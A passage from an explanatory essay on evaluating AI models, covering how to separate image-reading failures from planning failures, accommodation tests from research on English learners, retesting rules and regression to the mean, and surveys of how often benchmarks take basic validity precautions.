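One assumption behind the multiplication, which may not hold, is that reading errors and planning errors are independent. Suppose that, out of 100 maps, Model R misreads 45 and would fail to plan a route on 10 even from a list. If all 10 are among the 45 it misreads, it will solve 55 drawings, and if none are, it will solve 45. Large maps are probably harder both to read and to plan, so some overlap is likely. For Model S the same reasoning gives a range of 85 to 90, so overlap could not explain a score of 50. Since both versions use the same maps, the evaluator can avoid this assumption by counting the maps that a model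 both transcribed correctly and solved from the list.

The calculation also assumes that a model never gets the right answer after misreading a map. If the questions had four answer choices, Model R would guess correctly on about a quarter of the maps it misread. Its predicted score would rise to 0.495 + 0.45 × 0.25, or about 61%, and misreading would no longer explain the whole gap. Asking for the route itself makes lucky guesses rarer only if the maps are large enough. The small map has just two routes from A to D, so a model that saw only the letters would have a good chance of guessing the right one.

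Finally, planning has to be equally difficult in both versions. A drawing to scale might make the shortest route obvious, and a list might happen to begin with the streets on that route. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing the maps not to scale and shuffling the lists. A model that writes less when it sees an image, as Qwen3-VL-8B did, also breaks this requirement, and the effect would show up in the unexplained part of the gap.

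Even if all the assumptions hold, 100 maps are too few for a precise answer. The standard error is 5 points for a score of 50% on 100 maps and about 4.8 points for Model R's predicted score. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so the near-perfect match for Model R is partly luck. Using 400 maps would halve the uncertainty.

Another check is to increase the access demand in steps while keeping the planning the same, for example by drawing the numbers smaller and smaller. If misreading is the cause, the score should fall as the numbers shrink. Similarly, when Hua and colleagues replaced words in questions with pictures, models lost 13.5 points with one picture and around 20 with more. The loss grew more slowly than the number of pictures, perhaps because the rest of the question helped the models interpret them.

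### The accommodation test

Schools that test English learners in mathematics sometimes give them a glossary or simpler wording. Researchers give both versions of the test to English learners and fluent speakers to find out whether the change removes a language barrier or just makes the test easier. A change that removes only a language barrier should help the learners much more than the fluent speakers. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) calls this expectation the interaction hypothesis.

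Of the 13 studies of English learners that the Council lists, two clearly showed the expected pattern, two partly showed it, seven did not, and two were inconclusive. In one study, simpler English narrowed the score gap between English learners and native speakers, but mainly because the native speakers did worse with it. Researchers therefore need to look at each group's scores as well as the gap.

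The average benefit of accommodations for English learners is small. *Are Accommodations for English Learners on State Accountability Assessments Evidence-Based?* (Rios, Ihlenfeldt and Chavez, 2020) combined 26 studies with 11,069 learners and found an average gain of 0.16 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The results varied widely, and no single type of accommodation was clearly effective.

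An average over all English learners includes many who read English fairly well and had little to gain. Li and Suen, in *The Effects of Test Accommodations for English Language Learners*, found almost the same average, but English proficiency was the only factor that significantly predicted the size of the gain. According to Rios and colleagues, learners with low proficiency gained 0.57 standard deviations in that analysis, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 72nd. One would expect this pattern if language was the obstacle. Rios and colleagues' own analysis also suggested a larger benefit for these learners, but the difference could have been due to chance, since only four of the 24 studies in that comparison included a low-proficiency group.

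The help also has to suit the student. *Rethinking “Standardization” for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access* (Tindal, 2025) cites a review in which Spanish versions of tests helped students taught in Spanish and hurt those taught in English. A student who learned fractions in English may not know the Spanish terms, even if the family speaks Spanish at home.

An evaluator can run the same comparison on AI models with weak and strong vision. The evaluator uses the access check to sort the models into the two groups, then gives every model both versions of the maps. The scores in this table are invented.

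| | Drawn map | Street list | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with weak vision | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Models with strong vision | 62% | 66% | 4 points |

The drawings seem to have held back the models with weak vision. If the models with strong vision had also gained 40 points, the lists would probably have been easier for reasons unrelated to vision.

The evaluator must measure vision separately instead of inferring it from the gap between text and image scores. *VisTIRA* (2026) reports scores on mathematics problems presented as text and as images. Scores were lower on the images by 1.1 points for Qwen3-VL-4B, 5.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 6.0 for GPT-5. The paper attributes the Qwen3-VL models' small loss to stronger vision and better training, which is plausible, but the scores alone cannot show which of the two mattered. A model might also lose little because it reasons at the same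 length for text and images.

The comparison also fails if the strong group has no room to improve. Wang and colleagues gave an old model, LLaVA-1.5, a set of picture puzzles about cause and effect. It solved 22% of them alone and 82.5% when the stronger GPT-4o described the pictures for it. GPT-4o solved 93% alone, so no description could have raised its score by more than 7 points. LLaVA-1.5 had room to gain far more, whatever the reason for the gain. Puzzles that the stronger model solves only about 60% of the time would make the comparison more informative.

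In a control condition of the same experiment, LLaVA-1.5 solved 34.5% of the puzzles using its own descriptions, so having a description at all added 12.5 points. Using GPT-4o's descriptions instead added another 48 points. GPT-4o received each picture separately, so its descriptions are unlikely to have given away the answers.

A change can pass the accommodation test and still make the scores measure the wrong skill. The National Research Council gives the example of a class that takes two spelling tests, the second with a dictionary. If the English learners improve and the native speakers do not, the result fits the interaction hypothesis, but the second test measures how well students look words up. The street lists could have a similar flaw if they always began with the shortest route, because the order would hint at the answer. Models with weak vision may also be weak planners, and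 would then benefit most from the hint.

The Council therefore recommends comparing scores with evidence from outside the test. In one research program on college admissions, some students with learning disabilities had up to 12 hours for the SAT, while other students had about three. The students with disabilities later earned lower college grades than their scores predicted, and the shortfall was larger for those who had taken more extra time. This suggests that the extra time more than made up for the disability. The delivery company could check whether models with the same score on the lists plan equally good routes from its own database.

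### Retesting after a failure

The army meant low scorers on the Alpha to go on to the Beta and then to an individual examination, but many never reached the next stage. An evaluator can adapt that sequence for a model and write the rules down before the first test:

1. When the model fails a drawn map, look at its transcription of that map.
2. If the transcription is wrong, give the model the same map as a list. If it is right, ask again in two other wordings, with room to work step by step.
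3. If the model still fails, have a person read its working. This corresponds to the army's individual examination.
4. Give the same retests to an equally large random sample of the maps that the model solved the first time, or to all of them if there are fewer.
5. If a retest does not take place, record the result as undetermined and not as a failure.

The fourth rule is there because low scores tend to rise on a second attempt even when nothing has changed. This tendency, called regression to the mean, arises because a low score is often partly bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat in full. Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist, found a similar effect in inheritance when he had friends grow sweet peas from seeds of seven different weights. The offspring differed from the average by only a third as much as the parent seeds did (Clauser, Clauser and Clauser, 2025, in *The History of Educational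 Measurement*).

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 maps on any attempt. It fails about 50 of them the first time. If the evaluator retests only those 50, the model will solve about 25, and its score will rise from 50% to 75% although its ability is the same. After three rounds of retesting only the failures, it will have solved about 94%. If the evaluator also retests the 50 maps the model solved the first time, the model will fail about 25 of them, which cancels out the gain.

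Retaking a test can also raise people's scores. The National Research Council cites two studies in which students with learning disabilities retook a test with extra time and gained three times as much as students who retook it under ordinary conditions. If both groups would have gained equally without the extra time, about a third of the first group's gain came from retaking the test.

*Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that retests of AI models can be useful but can also mislead. The researchers took the questions that four models had failed on 17 benchmarks and tried two kinds of help. In the first, a stronger model described the image without seeing the question, and the original model answered again using the description. In the second, the original model described the image and a stronger model answered from that description. The researchers counted the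 second kind only if the stronger model could also answer from the image itself, so that they didn't blame the original model's reasoning for questions that were too hard for both models.

On the benchmark MME, better descriptions fixed more of Gemma-3-27B's failures than a better reasoner did, while the reverse was true for two Qwen models. So the same test can be mainly a vision problem for one model and a reasoning problem for another. On MathVista, which is meant to test mathematical reasoning with pictures, better descriptions fixed more failures than better reasoning did for all four models.

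That last result may partly reflect the number of attempts. The original model tried descriptions from two stronger models, each with and without the image, so it had four chances to recover, and any success counted. The better-reasoning condition allowed only two chances, one for each stronger model. On a question with four choices, random guessing would succeed at least once in four attempts about 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴), but only 44% in two. The real effect is probably much smaller, because a model's repeated answers to one question are not independent guesses, but it biases the comparison toward the explanation that the models could not see.

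A fair comparison would allow the same number of attempts with each kind of help and also repeat the questions without help. If retrying without help let the model answer 30% of the questions it had failed, and retrying with better descriptions let it answer 50%, the descriptions would account for about 20 percentage points.

### How often benchmarks take these precautions

The most thorough survey of benchmark validity is *Measuring what Matters* by Andrew Bean and colleagues. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The table shows how many of them took some basic precautions.

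| Precaution | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

The first two figures probably make the benchmarks look better than they are. Nearly half of the definitions were of concepts with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness." The reviewers also interpreted "evidence" generously, counting papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The figures are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who checked the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The survey leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it provides little information about the tests that AI developers run privately.

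Access demands were common in these benchmarks. About a fifth required answers in a structured format such as JSON, which lays out data with brackets and labels and is itself difficult for some models. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such skills separately and letting the model try again if the format is wrong. I think the second try should only let the model reformat the answer it has already given, because solving the problem again would give it another chance to get the answer right by luck.

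Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems whose difficulty, according to its creators, came from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. They suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires, which would help show whether a model's failures cluster in the problems that are hard to read. GSM8K also requires arithmetic, so its creators gave their model a calculator. The survey proposes accepting an expression as the answer and having the scoring program calculate the result. Under that rule, a recruit could have received full credit for his reasoning on the Alpha's U-boat problem by writing out the sum without solving it.

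*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the convergent and discriminant checks described earlier to 56 benchmarks. These checks examine how the benchmarks behave, whereas reading papers shows only what the designers reported.

Developers' incentives can also get in the way of better testing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including misaligned incentives and the risk of gaming. A developer that wants to advertise a high score has good reason to look for access demands that lowered it, but little reason to look for lucky guesses that raised it. If the test measures a dangerous capability, the developer may prefer a low score and so have little reason to try a second format.
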